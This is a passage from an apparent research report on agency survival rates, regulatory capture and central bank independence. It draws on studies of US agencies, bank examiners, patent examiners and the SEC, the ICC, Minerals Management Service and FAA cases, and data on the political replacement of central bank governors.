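The evidence that fixed terms affect agency survival is weak, since the estimate passes only a lenient test of significance. Lewis also tested whether survival was affected by an agency's exclusion from the president's former power to reorganize agencies. The estimated effect is very large but unreliable, because only one excluded agency, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, had ended.

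Agencies with a single head were about three times as likely as commissions to survive 50 years, after allowing for other features. The model's combined coefficients imply that a commission with fixed terms but no party limit has a typical lifetime about 23% shorter than an ordinary agency's. With a party limit as well, its typical lifetime is about 2.5 times the ordinary agency's. These figures are rough because only 23 agencies had party limits.

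Lewis argues that insulated agencies last longer because their policies stay close to what the median member of Congress wants. That member's views change slowly, whereas a new president can shift an ordinary agency's policy sharply and give Congress a reason to abolish it. Fixed terms and party limits help test this idea because they don't make an agency legally harder to close. If agencies with these features last longer, legal difficulty can't be the whole explanation. But Lewis had no measure of agencies' policies, so he had to assume that insulated agencies were closer to Congress.

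Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Some agencies gained their budget exemption after they were created, and Lewis could not tell which. An agency that lives longer has more time to win an exemption, so the 60% may partly reflect survival leading to exemptions. Groups that persuade Congress to insulate an agency may also defend it later, whether or not the insulation helps. Lewis controlled for the type of work an agency did and for divided government at its creation, but had no direct measure of how much support it had.

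Agencies that last longer are not always more independent. Lewis cites Snyder and Weingast's finding that new presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board through appointments, even though its members serve fixed terms. Fixed terms may protect independence even less now, because many US commissioners lost their protection from dismissal in 2026.

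### The New Deal agencies as a second test

The New Deal agencies allow a cleaner comparison in one respect, because all 63 were created under the same president and party during the same economic crisis. Boin and colleagues found that the effects of some design features reversed as agencies aged. Having a board or commission raised an agency's risk of abolition for about its first six and a half years and lowered it afterwards. Placing an agency outside the existing bureaucracy had a similar effect, which reversed at about five and a half years.

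The exact turning points deserve little weight. The fullest model estimates 20 coefficients from 47 terminations. It covers 1,854 agency-years, but those without a termination add much less information than their number suggests. Two measures of an agency's distance from the president also gave opposite results. Under one measure, distance raised the risk of termination at first and lowered it after about four years, while under the other it lowered the risk at first and raised it after about 14.

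Expiry dates had no clear effect on how long the New Deal agencies lasted, and some agencies outlived theirs. In the larger set of independent agencies, Boin and colleagues found that a planned expiry multiplied an agency's risk of being abolished at any given time by about two and a half or slightly more. Agencies with the smallest budgets had about three times the risk of the others. A founder can therefore influence an agency's chances of survival, but these results don't show a reliable way to do so.

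### Agencies that change their mission

If design cannot guarantee survival, an agency might protect itself by adapting. Boin and colleagues tested this by tracking changes in the mission statements that the 142 independent agencies supplied to the federal government's manual. On average, agencies made one minor change about every five years, though 42 never made any. Mission changes had no clear overall effect on survival, but their timing relative to new legislation did affect it.

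Agencies that changed their mission one year before Congress passed a law affecting them had about 7.4 times the usual hazard of abolition, and those that changed it two years before had 4.1 times the usual hazard. Agencies that changed it two years after the law had about an eighth of the usual hazard. Boin and colleagues suggest that unprompted change draws political attention and makes an agency look troubled. They conclude that an agency that wants to survive does best to wait for instructions.

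The finding is hard to interpret because a mission change counts as proactive only if a law follows within two years, which singles out agencies that were about to attract Congress's attention. Some of them may have rewritten their missions because they knew they were in trouble. Mission statements also miss small changes in working methods, as the authors acknowledge. Still, the result suggests that a body overseeing a fast-changing industry faces a conflict, because its methods may go out of date if it waits for legislation, but it may appear to exceed its mandate if it moves first.

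Competition between agencies may also affect their survival. *Explaining the survival of public organizations* (van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues, 2018) applied a theory developed for businesses to the same 142 agencies. The theory predicts that growth in the number of organizations helps them at first, but harms them once there are too many for the available money and political support. The paper found that the number of agencies did affect survival. Lewis had found a lower risk of abolition in years when the government created many agencies, perhaps because budgets were growing too. Both results could be right, since the number of agencies created in a year is different from the total competing for funds.

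### Agencies under British ministers

Lewis's results come from a system in which the president and both chambers of Congress normally have to agree before a statutory agency can close. In a parliamentary system with two main parties, a new majority can change the law much more easily, so formal protection should make less difference. British agencies do have high termination rates. Kuipers and colleagues describe a study by Greasley and Hanretty in which 58% of agencies ended within 23 years. In the study whose definition they suspect of bias, also of British agencies, 71% did. These shares imply rates of 3.8% and 5.4% a year if all the agencies existed at the start, and higher rates if some were founded later.

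The comparison with the United States is still uncertain because Greasley and Hanretty also use a broad definition, counting mergers, reorganizations and name changes as terminations. British ministers may close agencies more often than American presidents do, or researchers may be counting more events as closures.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology, had more protection than most agencies. It belonged to the legislative branch and was exempt from OMB budget review. In Lewis's study, that exemption had the strongest reliable association with survival. Congress closed the office in 1995, when it was 23 years old and well past the ages at which Carpenter and Lewis found the greatest risk.

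In Carpenter and Lewis's account, the office had over the years taken on subjects outside its original charter, such as health care. Democratic majorities overlooked the expansion, but many Republicans resented it. After the Republicans won control of Congress, their leaders abolished the office and presented the decision as a way to cut Congress's own budget.

The case fits the general finding that changes of party control are dangerous for agencies, but the statistical model would not have predicted the timing. A Republican was president when Congress created the office in 1972, so Lewis's coding counts Bill Clinton, a Democrat, as an opposing president both before and after the 1994 election. That election replaced unified government with divided government, which normally lowers the risk. With other conditions held constant, Lewis's coefficients put the hazard about a third lower in 1995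 than in 1994. The model gives most of its weight to the presidency, but this office depended on Congress for its work and money, and its budget exemption protected it only from the White House.

The learning model does not fit perfectly either. In the model, one politician judges an agency by a constant standard. Here, one majority tolerated the office's conduct and the next held it against the office, and the account mentions no scandal or major failure just before the closure. The expansion does look like the unprompted adaptation that Boin and colleagues found risky, though a single case can't confirm their result.

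### When abolition and loss of integrity come apart

In termination data, the Office of Technology Assessment counts as a failure in 1995, but nothing in Carpenter and Lewis's account suggests that it had stopped doing useful work or had come under anyone's control. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics may even have been abolished because its staff published findings that powerful people disliked. Both agencies could have kept their integrity until they were abolished.

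In 1989, after a highly publicized crisis in the savings and loan industry, Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which had regulated the industry, and divided its regulatory work among other bodies. A survival curve shows the board surviving until 1989, even though the failure that led to its abolition came earlier. The data also record its abolition in the same way as the closure of a relief agency that had finished its work.

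Carpenter and Lewis left out agencies that stayed open but that budget cuts had made ineffective. They mention the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Civil Aeronautics Board as arguable cases. They consider such cases rare and often followed by formal closure, but give no count. If agencies ended at 3.9% a year and another 2% of the working ones became ineffective or captured each year, the half-life of working agencies would be about 12 years instead of 18.

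Most of the agencies in these studies ran programs rather than overseeing more powerful bodies. Lewis (2004) estimated that regulators, whose role is closer to oversight, had a 48% chance of surviving 50 years, compared with 25% for other agencies. Lewis's data exclude advisory commissions and the offices of inspectors general, which investigate waste and misconduct inside federal departments.

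## Regulatory capture: how it happens and how often it is found

Termination records do not show capture, and nobody has measured how often it happens. Researchers have tested for leniency in a few places, such as bank supervision and patent review, and found signs of capture in some and the opposite in others. Histories of individual agencies show more about how capture starts and how governments repair it, but most of the cases became well known because something went badly wrong.

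### How capture might work

Marver Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) describes capture as a kind of aging. A campaign against an industry's abuses may take 20 years or more to produce a law creating a commission. The young commission is eager but inexperienced, and well-funded companies fight it in court. Once the public loses interest, the commission has few allies and tries to get along with the industry. In old age it mainly protects the companies, until a scandal starts the cycle again. If Bernstein was right, the risk of capture rises with age, even if the risk of abolition falls.

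The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that an industry often obtains regulation for its own benefit from the start, so no decline is necessary. Politicians can offer limits on new competitors or on prices in exchange for the industry's votes and money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a limit on new competitors costs 10 million customers $3 a year each and earns five established firms $4 million a year each. The customers lose $30 million in total and the firms gain only $20 million. But no customer will spend a day fighting over $3, whereas each firm could spend $1 million a year on politics and still gain $3 million.

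Stigler worried about regulation that shuts out competitors. An oversight body is more likely to fail by being too lenient. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) use the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. They argue that most of the alarm about capture in recent decades concerns this kind.

Later writers described ways for companies to influence regulators without buying political support. A regulator may depend on a company for the data and expertise it needs to judge that company. Its staff may hope to work in the industry, or may fear that companies will retaliate through the courts or Congress. They may also come to share the industry's assumptions after years of contact, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. Bribery requires an agreement that a whistleblower could expose. *A Dynamic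 Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) points out that job prospects can influence officials without any such agreement, because officials can see for themselves whom the industry hires. This kind of capture may therefore leave no direct evidence.

### What would prove capture

Stigler thought researchers could infer a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. This is difficult because nearly every regulation benefits somebody. For example, large textile firms that already complied with a federal limit on cotton dust stopped asking for changes to it. The economist W. Kip Viscusi concluded that they valued the limit as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the limit could also have lasted because US policy is hard to change or because the public supported it.

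They propose a stricter test. Anyone who claims that an industry has captured a regulator should:

- set out a view of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest
- show that the industry intended this, acted to bring it about, and plausibly caused a significant part of the change

Few cases pass this test. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to decide which airlines could fly which routes, probably comes closest in the United States. Even there, they find the evidence on the third point incomplete.

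The first requirement is hard to meet because people disagree about the public interest. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests measuring it by the aims in statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This gives researchers a definite standard to compare decisions with, but it will miss capture that happened when Congress wrote the statute, since a regulator can faithfully enforce a weak law that the industry obtained.

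Because Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires intent, it also excludes some losses of integrity. If examiners adopt the industry's outlook through long contact, and no company set out to persuade them, the agency does not count as captured, even though it may have stopped doing its job. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard could miss real cases, but consider false accusations of capture the more common mistake.

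Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation or a completely new system, while weak capture only reduces the benefits of regulation. They expect weak capture to be fairly common. A dataset that labeled every agency either captured or independent would hide this difference.

### Bank examiners who take turns

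Comparing a strict regulator with a lenient one is usually misleading, because companies can often choose between them. Risky banks may seek out the lenient regulator, and their failures are then weak evidence about the regulator. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by studying state-chartered banks in the US. Since the mid-1990s, most of these banks have alternated between examinations by their state's banking department and by a federal regulator, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The turns come every 12 or 18 months, depending mainly on the bank's size. Neither the bank nor its financial health determines whose turn it is, so a consistent difference in ratings must come from the regulators.

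Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5. Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%. Agarwal and colleagues describe federal regulators as almost twice as likely to downgrade, though these shares give a ratio of about 1.6. Federal examiners made 69% of the downgrades to 3 or worse but only 45% of the upgrades, so state examiners were partly undoing the federal decisions.

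Later outcomes suggest that these differences reflect lenient state examiners rather than overly strict federal ones. A bank whose past gap between federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger was about 40% more likely to get into serious trouble. States with larger gaps also had more bank failures. The paper cautions that the best number of troubled banks is not zero, since an economy needs some risk-taking.

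They then asked why state examiners were more lenient. The gap grew by about 50% when local unemployment rose by one standard deviation, which suggests that states were reluctant to put local jobs and lending at risk. The gap was smaller in states that spent more on training and had more experienced examiners. Measures of state corruption explained little of the gap. In the more lenient states, fewer examiners went on to jobs in finance, the opposite of what we would expect if examiners were trading leniency for jobs.

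This is good evidence that the revolving door isn't the main reason for the differences between states, but it doesn't rule out capture. Agarwal and colleagues use the share of examiners who later found work in finance to measure both the quality of the staff and the temptation to please future employers. If good examiners are stricter and also more likely to be hired in finance, their quality could hide some leniency caused by the hope of a job. The gap was also about 30% wider for banks one standard deviation larger than average. This could be because large banks pay more in fees to state regulators, but it could also be because they employ more people or are harder to examine. Because the study compares two regulators with each other, it cannot show whether both were too lenient.

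The alternation itself seems to have made supervision more lenient, with no sign that the banks had captured either regulator. Congress encouraged it in a 1994 law to reduce paperwork for banks that had faced both examiners in the same year. Once a bank began alternating, its ratings improved compared with those of similar banks outside the system, and it reported fewer bad loans.

### Do officials go easy on future employers?

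Patent examiners offer a more direct test of the revolving door. They decide whether to grant patents, and many leave for law firms that file patent applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. The patent office assigns applications within each technical field more or less at random, so examiners can't pick easy cases from firms they like.

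Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them than to others. They also granted 6.2% to 11% more to other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, perhaps because they hoped to work at those firms too. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. The patents they granted to future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common sign of lower quality.

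This meets part of the Carpenter and Moss test, because decisions moved away from a reasonable standard of quality and toward the firms' interest. It does not show that the firms did anything to cause the leniency. Tabakovic and Wollmann say that tacit understandings or social norms would produce the same pattern as explicit deals.

An official who wants a better-paid job could also try to impress employers by being tough. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) tested this with 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. Those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been more aggressive while in government. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for this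 kind of work, rather than the median firm, was associated with 28% higher damages and a 7.4% higher likelihood that the SEC had charged the company's chief executive.

The two results are compatible because the studies make different comparisons. Tabakovic and Wollmann compare how one examiner treats different firms, while deHaan and colleagues compare lawyers with one another. An official could be strict in general and still favor one possible employer. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) describes a study of analysts at the credit rating agency Moody's that found both patterns. Investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts, but a bank was also more likely to hire an analyst who had been lenient toward it.

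The SEC study also covers only cases that the agency had already filed. A lawyer who wanted to help a future employer's clients might do so by not bringing a case, and the SEC doesn't release data on the people it investigated but never charged. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) offers some evidence on this point. Federal employees whose base salary reaches a threshold, $172,400 in 2021, may not contact their former agency on behalf of others for a year after they leave. In 33 agencies, an unusual number of employees earned just under the threshold. The SEC was exempt until 2013, and its employees' salaries began to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended. SEC lawyers above the threshold then became more active in enforcement, which suggests that the prospect of outside work had been holding them back.

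Stricter rules may not help much, since employees can avoid them by staying below the threshold. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that a two-year ban would reduce leniency by only 0.5%.

Evidence about agency heads suggests the opposite. Duchin and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, found that agencies brought 53% more enforcement actions a year under heads who had moved between government and the private sector. But a president who wants more enforcement may recruit experienced outsiders to lead it, so the increase may reflect the president's aims rather than the heads' backgrounds. Emery and Faccio conclude that research has not settled whether the revolving door mainly rewards favors or expertise.

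The type of work may explain some of the disagreement. A patent examiner makes many decisions about individual firms, and Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the supervisor's approval as mostly a rubber stamp. An SEC trial lawyer faces an opponent who can judge the lawyer's skill. The risk of capture is probably greatest where one official can do a valuable favor that nobody else will check.

### The Interstate Commerce Commission, 1887–1995

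Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to stop railroads from charging unfair rates. Five years later Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president by letter not to seek its abolition. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though its supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that it would grow friendlier to the railroads with age. Bernstein and others relied on this letter as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only a prediction by someone with an interest in the outcome.

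According to the letter, the commission was also weak because the courts had limited its functions. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission had no power to set rates, and a second ruling that year made the ban on overcharging for short journeys almost useless. Judges therefore caused the commission's first well-documented failure, ten years after its founding. Congress repaired the damage in 1906 by giving the commission power to set maximum rates.

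The evidence of capture is stronger for later decades. In 1935 Congress extended the commission's authority to trucking, and the commission used it to limit the entry of new truckers. In 1948 Congress overrode President Truman's veto to let carriers agree on rates without breaking antitrust law. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1952 that the commission had come to depend on the railroads for political support. But the statutes themselves provided much of this protection from competition, so by Carpenter's baseline the commission was partly doing what Congress had told it to do.

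Congress removed most of the protection in 1980 and abolished the commission in 1995. The trucking companies and the Teamsters union opposed the 1980 trucking law and lost. Stigler's theory doesn't easily explain their defeat, because the people who gained most from deregulation were unorganized customers. Bernstein's theory fits the commission's history better, but that history isn't an independent test, because the commission was one of the cases Bernstein based the theory on.

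### The Minerals Management Service, 1982–2010

The Interior Department set up the Minerals Management Service in 1982 to collect royalties on oil and gas from federal land and waters. The service also leased offshore areas to oil companies and regulated safety on their platforms, so it raised money from the same drilling it might have to stop.

In an early documented failure, the service for years let companies calculate the royalties they owed from oil prices that they posted themselves. In 1996 a federal task force concluded that companies in California had probably underpaid. To correct this, the service drafted a rule based on market prices, but Congress used provisions in spending bills to delay it until 2000.

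In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that about a third of the staff in one royalty program had accepted gifts from oil companies, and that some had used drugs or had sex with industry employees. A second report, in May 2010, found that an inspector in the Louisiana office had carried out four inspections of a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it. By then the Deepwater Horizon rig had exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill. Within a month of the explosion, the department announced that it would split the service into three bodies, one each for leasing, safety and revenue.

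Commentators quickly blamed the spill on capture. The gifts show that some employees had improper relationships with the industry, but the royalty staff did not help approve the well, and nobody has shown that gifts changed the decisions that led to the explosion. The presidential commission on the spill also blamed a lack of money and technical expertise. In a chapter of the Carpenter and Moss volume, Christopher Carrigan attributes the service's priorities largely to elected politicians, who wanted more offshore oil and the revenue it brought. If Carrigan is right, the service followed those politicians too closely, and splitting it up would not change what the politicians wanted.

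### Aircraft certification at the Federal Aviation Administration

Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1958 as the Federal Aviation Agency. It certifies that new aircraft designs are safe, and the law lets it delegate much of the checking to the manufacturers' own employees. The FAA could hardly do without these employees, because they know the designs best, but relying on them makes it dependent on the companies for information.

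In June 1972, 14 years after the FAA was founded, a DC-10 lost its rear cargo door in flight and landed safely. FAA staff wanted a mandatory repair order, but the head of the agency agreed with the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, to rely on voluntary repairs. In March 1974 the same door came off another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. The FAA then made the repairs compulsory.

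Congress removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's safety mission in 1996, but the agency later delegated more of its work. A 2005 rule let manufacturers choose and manage the employees who acted for the FAA. Previously, the agency had appointed them itself. Boeing received this authority in 2009.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing had made the software more powerful late in development, and important FAA officials did not know. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

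Deception is different from capture, since a company can mislead even a fully independent regulator by hiding facts. But a 2020 House committee investigation also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging, which is closer to what Carpenter and Moss require. The delegation made both problems more likely, and Congress had expanded it in a law signed weeks before the first crash.

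In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and set penalties for supervisors who pressure them. The reform has had mixed results so far. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled its bolts. The failure was in manufacturing rather than design, but the FAA oversees both. The FAA then limited Boeing's production of the aircraft. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume the final safety approval of some new aircraft, a task the FAA had taken back for the 737 MAX in 2019.

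| Agency | Founded | Early documented failure | Repair | Later failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate Commerce Commission | 1887 | 1897: courts remove power over rates | 1906 | From 1935: truckers protected from competition | 1980 |
| Minerals Management Service | 1982 | 1996: task force finds royalties underpaid | 2000 | 2008–2010: gifts, then the oil spill | 2010 |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 1958 | 1972: voluntary repairs for the DC-10 door | 1974 | 2017: 737 MAX certified | 2020 |

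The early failures came 10 to 14 years after the agencies were founded, but these figures can't show how long regulators usually stay sound, since all three agencies were selected because they failed. The time to repair is more suggestive. The government acted within two years of each fatal disaster, while the protection of truckers, which raised prices without causing a disaster, lasted 45 years. An oversight body whose failures are gradual or hard to see may therefore stay captured much longer than one whose failures kill people.

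### Why there is no yearly rate of capture

To calculate a yearly rate of capture, researchers would need records of oversight bodies from their founding, including those that never made the news. They would have to write down in advance what each body should do, then judge its decisions every year without knowing whether a scandal followed. They would also need evidence of what companies intended, which is usually private until a court or legislature demands it. No existing dataset has all of this. Agarwal and colleagues come closest to repeated measurement, with 15 years of ratings, but they measure the gap between two regulators, not when either one failed.

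Capture can also end, so a single survey of agencies would not be enough. Suppose independent agencies become captured at a rate c each year and captured ones recover at a rate r. If both rates stay constant, the captured share eventually settles at

c / (c + r).

A survey that found 20% of agencies captured would be consistent with yearly capture and recovery rates of 1% and 4%, or of 5% and 20%. A new agency would have a 61% chance of going 50 years without being captured at the lower rates, but an 8% chance at the higher ones. Researchers would need to observe the same agencies repeatedly to distinguish between these possibilities.

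Counting scandals does not show how common capture is, because investigators look hardest after a disaster. Suppose 20 of 100 agencies are captured for a whole decade, and that each year a captured agency has a 2% chance of a disaster and an independent one has a 1% chance. Over the decade, about four captured agencies and eight independent ones would have at least one disaster. If investigators examined only those twelve and judged them all correctly, they would find a third of them captured, well above the true rate of 20%, and would miss the other 16 or so captured agencies. If they blamed capture for every disaster, they would also be wrong about the eight independent agencies.

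## Central banks: independence in law and in practice

Nobody has a yearly rate of capture for regulators, but researchers have come closer to one for central banks, because nearly every country has a central bank, its head changes every few years, and the press reports its quarrels with the government. A central bank sets short-term interest rates and controls the supply of money. An independent central bank can check the government by refusing to cut rates before an election or to print money to cover a deficit. Governments rarely remove this independence by law, but they interfere much more often without changing the law.

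### Why governments give up control

A cut in interest rates usually raises output and employment fairly soon, while much of the inflation comes later. A government facing an election may therefore promise low inflation and then break the promise. Workers and companies learn to expect this, so they raise wages and prices in advance. The country ends up with higher inflation and no lasting gain in output.

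Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, include a simple version of the standard model. The policymaker dislikes inflation but wants output to be θ percent above its normal level, and gives output a weight of α relative to inflation. Extra output raises inflation at a rate κ, and expected inflation feeds into current inflation at a rate β. Inflation then settles at

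π* = κθ / (1 − β + κ²/α).

When β is close to 1, this is roughly αθ/κ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that θ is 2, α is 0.3 and κ is 0.2. Inflation then settles at about 3% a year, and output stays very close to its normal level because everyone has anticipated the policy. If α is 0.1 instead, inflation settles at about 1%.

Legal independence is meant to shield the policymaker from political pressure, which can raise θ. The economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested another remedy, appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than the public does and so has a lower α.

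### How the law changed

The usual way to score legal independence comes from a 1992 article by Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti. Researchers rate the central bank's statute from 0 to 1 on four subjects: the appointment and tenure of the bank's governor, the bank's objectives, its authority over monetary policy, and the limits on its lending to the government. The weighted version of the index counts the limits on lending most heavily. *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga 2025) applies these criteria to 192 countries from 1970 to 2023.

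Another widely used index, by Davide Romelli, also covers subjects such as transparency. Its scores correlate at 0.75 with Garriga's, so even researchers who read the same statutes disagree somewhat about a bank's legal independence.

Garriga found 345 reforms that increased legal independence and 74 that reduced it. Reform was most common in the 1990s, when newly independent and democratizing countries wrote many of the new laws. The world average score for legal independence has stayed at around 0.6 since 2010. Reforms since 2000 have not generally given governors more protection, and in Latin America and the Caribbean that protection has weakened on average.

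Reforms that reduced central bank independence made up 24% of the reforms since 2000, compared with about 13% before. Most of that change comes from a fall in the number of reforms that increased independence. Reductions happened in about 0.7% of country-years before 2000 and 0.9% after. Over the whole period the rate was 0.8% a year, so a central bank would have about an 85% chance of going 20 years without one.

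These counts measure legal weakening imperfectly. A small reduction counts the same as a large one, and some reforms raised the total score while weakening one kind of protection. About 16% of the observations are for countries that share a central bank, such as members of the euro area, so one change can count several times.

### Governors replaced for political reasons

A statute may not describe what happens in practice, so researchers have long used the turnover of central bank governors as a second measure of independence. If governors leave more often than their legal terms imply, the government is probably pushing them out. But a governor who does whatever the president wants may stay for years, and some governors leave early for reasons unrelated to politics.

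Bolhuis and colleagues therefore looked at the reasons for 132 changes of governor in 28 economies from 2000 to 2024. They coded a change as routine if it followed clear rules and they found no news reports of government displeasure with the old governor or political favor toward the new one. All three authors then independently read the news about the remaining cases. They set aside departures they agreed were due to a personal scandal, and coded the rest as political.

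Raghuram Rajan left India's central bank in 2016 after completing a three-year term. Bolhuis and colleagues still coded the change of governor as political, because previous governors had received two-year extensions and Rajan had come under public attack in the weeks before.

Of the 132 changes, 50 (38%) were coded as political. Across 28 economies over 25 years, or 700 country-years, the rate of political changes was 7.1% a year.

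| Event | Number | Country-years | Rate per year | Chance of 20 years without one, at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law reduces independence, 192 countries | 74 | 9,108 | 0.8% | 85% |
| Political change of governor, all 28 economies | 50 | 700 | 7.1% | 24% |
| Political change of governor, 11 advanced economies | 5 | 275 | 1.8% | 70% |
| Political change of governor, 17 emerging markets | 45 | 425 | 10.6% | 12% |

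Countries varied too much for the average of 7.1% to describe a typical one. If all 28 shared that rate, about five would have had no political change in 25 years, but 11 had none. In four emerging markets, at least three-quarters of all changes were political. A common rate fits the advanced economies better. Seven of the 11 had no political change, which is the number expected at a rate of 1.8%. That rate is based on only five events, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 4.2%.

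A political appointment also does not mean that the bank has lost its independence. The coding records why a governor was replaced, and the new governor may still resist the government. Bolhuis and colleagues classified 32 of the 50 political appointees as orthodox, meaning they relied on conventional tools and kept monetary policy separate from government finance. Some bad governors may also have replaced other bad governors, in which case the bank already lacked independence.

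The rate can also understate the problem. A government that gets what it wants through private pressure has no need to replace the governor, and a bank with a compliant governor may go many years without a replacement to record.

### What happened to inflation

Inflation was higher and less stable under political appointees than under other governors, even after accounting for persistent differences between countries and worldwide changes over time. Forecasters also trusted these appointees less. When inflation was one percentage point higher than expected, they raised their forecasts for the next year by 0.79 points under political appointees and 0.36 points under other governors.

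To better estimate the effect of a political change, Bolhuis and colleagues compared countries before and after one with countries that had none at the time. After the change, short-term interest rates fell, and inflation and economic growth rose, though the estimates are imprecise. The extra growth helps explain why governments are tempted to interfere. As the theory predicts, forecasts of long-term growth did not rise.

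Expectations of inflation five years ahead barely changed after the orthodox governors were appointed, but rose by about one percentage point in the two years after a government appointed an unorthodox governor for political reasons. This suggests that the choice of successor does more damage than the political interference itself.

Bolhuis and colleagues classified governors as orthodox or unorthodox using news from their whole terms, so a governor who gave in to the government and let inflation rise would be more likely to count as unorthodox. The label partly describes what the governor did in office, so it can't fully explain it, and nobody could have applied it reliably on the day of the appointment.

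### Pressure without dismissal

Governments can also pressure a central bank without changing its leadership. Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, searched regular country reports by two business-intelligence firms for accounts of such pressure on 118 central banks. About 10% of the banks faced it in an average year between 2010 and 2018. Nearly all the pressure was for looser monetary policy, such as lower interest rates.

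Binder's *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence*, which extends the data to the third quarter of 2019, reports that 39% of the banks came under pressure at least once. If the 10% under pressure each year had been selected at random, more than 60% would have come under pressure at least once. So the same banks tend to face pressure repeatedly, much as political changes of governor are concentrated in a few countries. Pressure was most widespread in the first quarter of 2019, when 14% of the banks faced it. The true figures may be higher, since the firms' analysts can report only the pressure they notice.

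Inflation tended to rise after political pressure on a central bank, even when the bank reportedly resisted. Binder suggests that the public may come to doubt the bank before it has done anything wrong. But the pressure may not have caused the inflation, since banks raise rates when they expect inflation, and politicians are most likely to complain when rates rise.

In Argentina, the government put pressure on the central bank before it changed the law. In 2010 President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner began using the bank's reserves to pay for government spending, and the governor, Martín Redrado, resigned. His successor was more compliant. In 2012 the government rewrote the bank's charter, adding growth and financial stability to its mandate and letting the government borrow reserves that the old charter had protected. Garriga's index records the loss of independence only in 2012, two years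 after the government began spending the reserves.

Populist governments seem especially likely to interfere, but researchers disagree about how. *Does Populism Erode Central Bank Independence?* (Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan, 2026) covers about 60 countries from 1996 to 2018. When populist rhetoric increased within a country, legal independence fell by 4.6 percentage points on Romelli's index or 11.7 on Garriga's. But populist governments were no more likely than others to replace a governor early. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that governments prefer quieter methods because dismissals alarm investors and provoke resistance.

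Gavin and Manger (2023), in *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence*, use a bargaining model to argue that populists can often subdue a central bank without changing its legal status. The two studies are compatible if governments usually start with pressure and change the law only when pressure fails or when they have the votes. Neither study shows that populists avoid dismissing governors altogether, and the 2026 study's data end in 2018, just before Turkey's president dismissed three governors in less than two years.

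### Why the law predicts so little

Binder found almost no relationship between a central bank's legal independence and how often it came under pressure. Bolhuis and colleagues, using Romelli's index, likewise found a very low correlation between legal scores and the share of governor changes that were political. Inflation expectations exceeded the official target by more in countries where political changes were common, but the size of this gap had no such relationship with the legal scores.

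Governments may find other ways to regain control that they have given up by law. *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline*, a policy brief, describes a "seesaw effect", in which a government undoes a reform by appointing a political ally as governor. Bolhuis and colleagues cite a study by Ioannidou and others that found more political appointments where reforms had strengthened central banks' independence. Countries with a history of interference may also adopt the strongest laws, because they most need to reassure investors. A high score for legal independence would then partly reflect past interference.

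The law still seems to have some effect. In Garriga's data, countries with higher legal scores tended to have lower inflation the following year, though this is not presented as a causal estimate. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025) found in *Long run inflation* that improvements in legal independence reduce inflation much more in the long run than in the short run. This would make sense if people believe in a statute only after years of compliance. A government's past behavior is a better guide than a bank's legal score to whether that bank will soon face interference.

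### Turkey

Turkey gave its central bank legal independence in 2001, during a financial crisis. Binder puts the bank's score for legal independence at about 0.9, near the 90th percentile, yet the bank came under pressure in 60% of the quarters from 2010 on. Binder also lists Turkey first among the countries whose central banks most often gave in to pressure.

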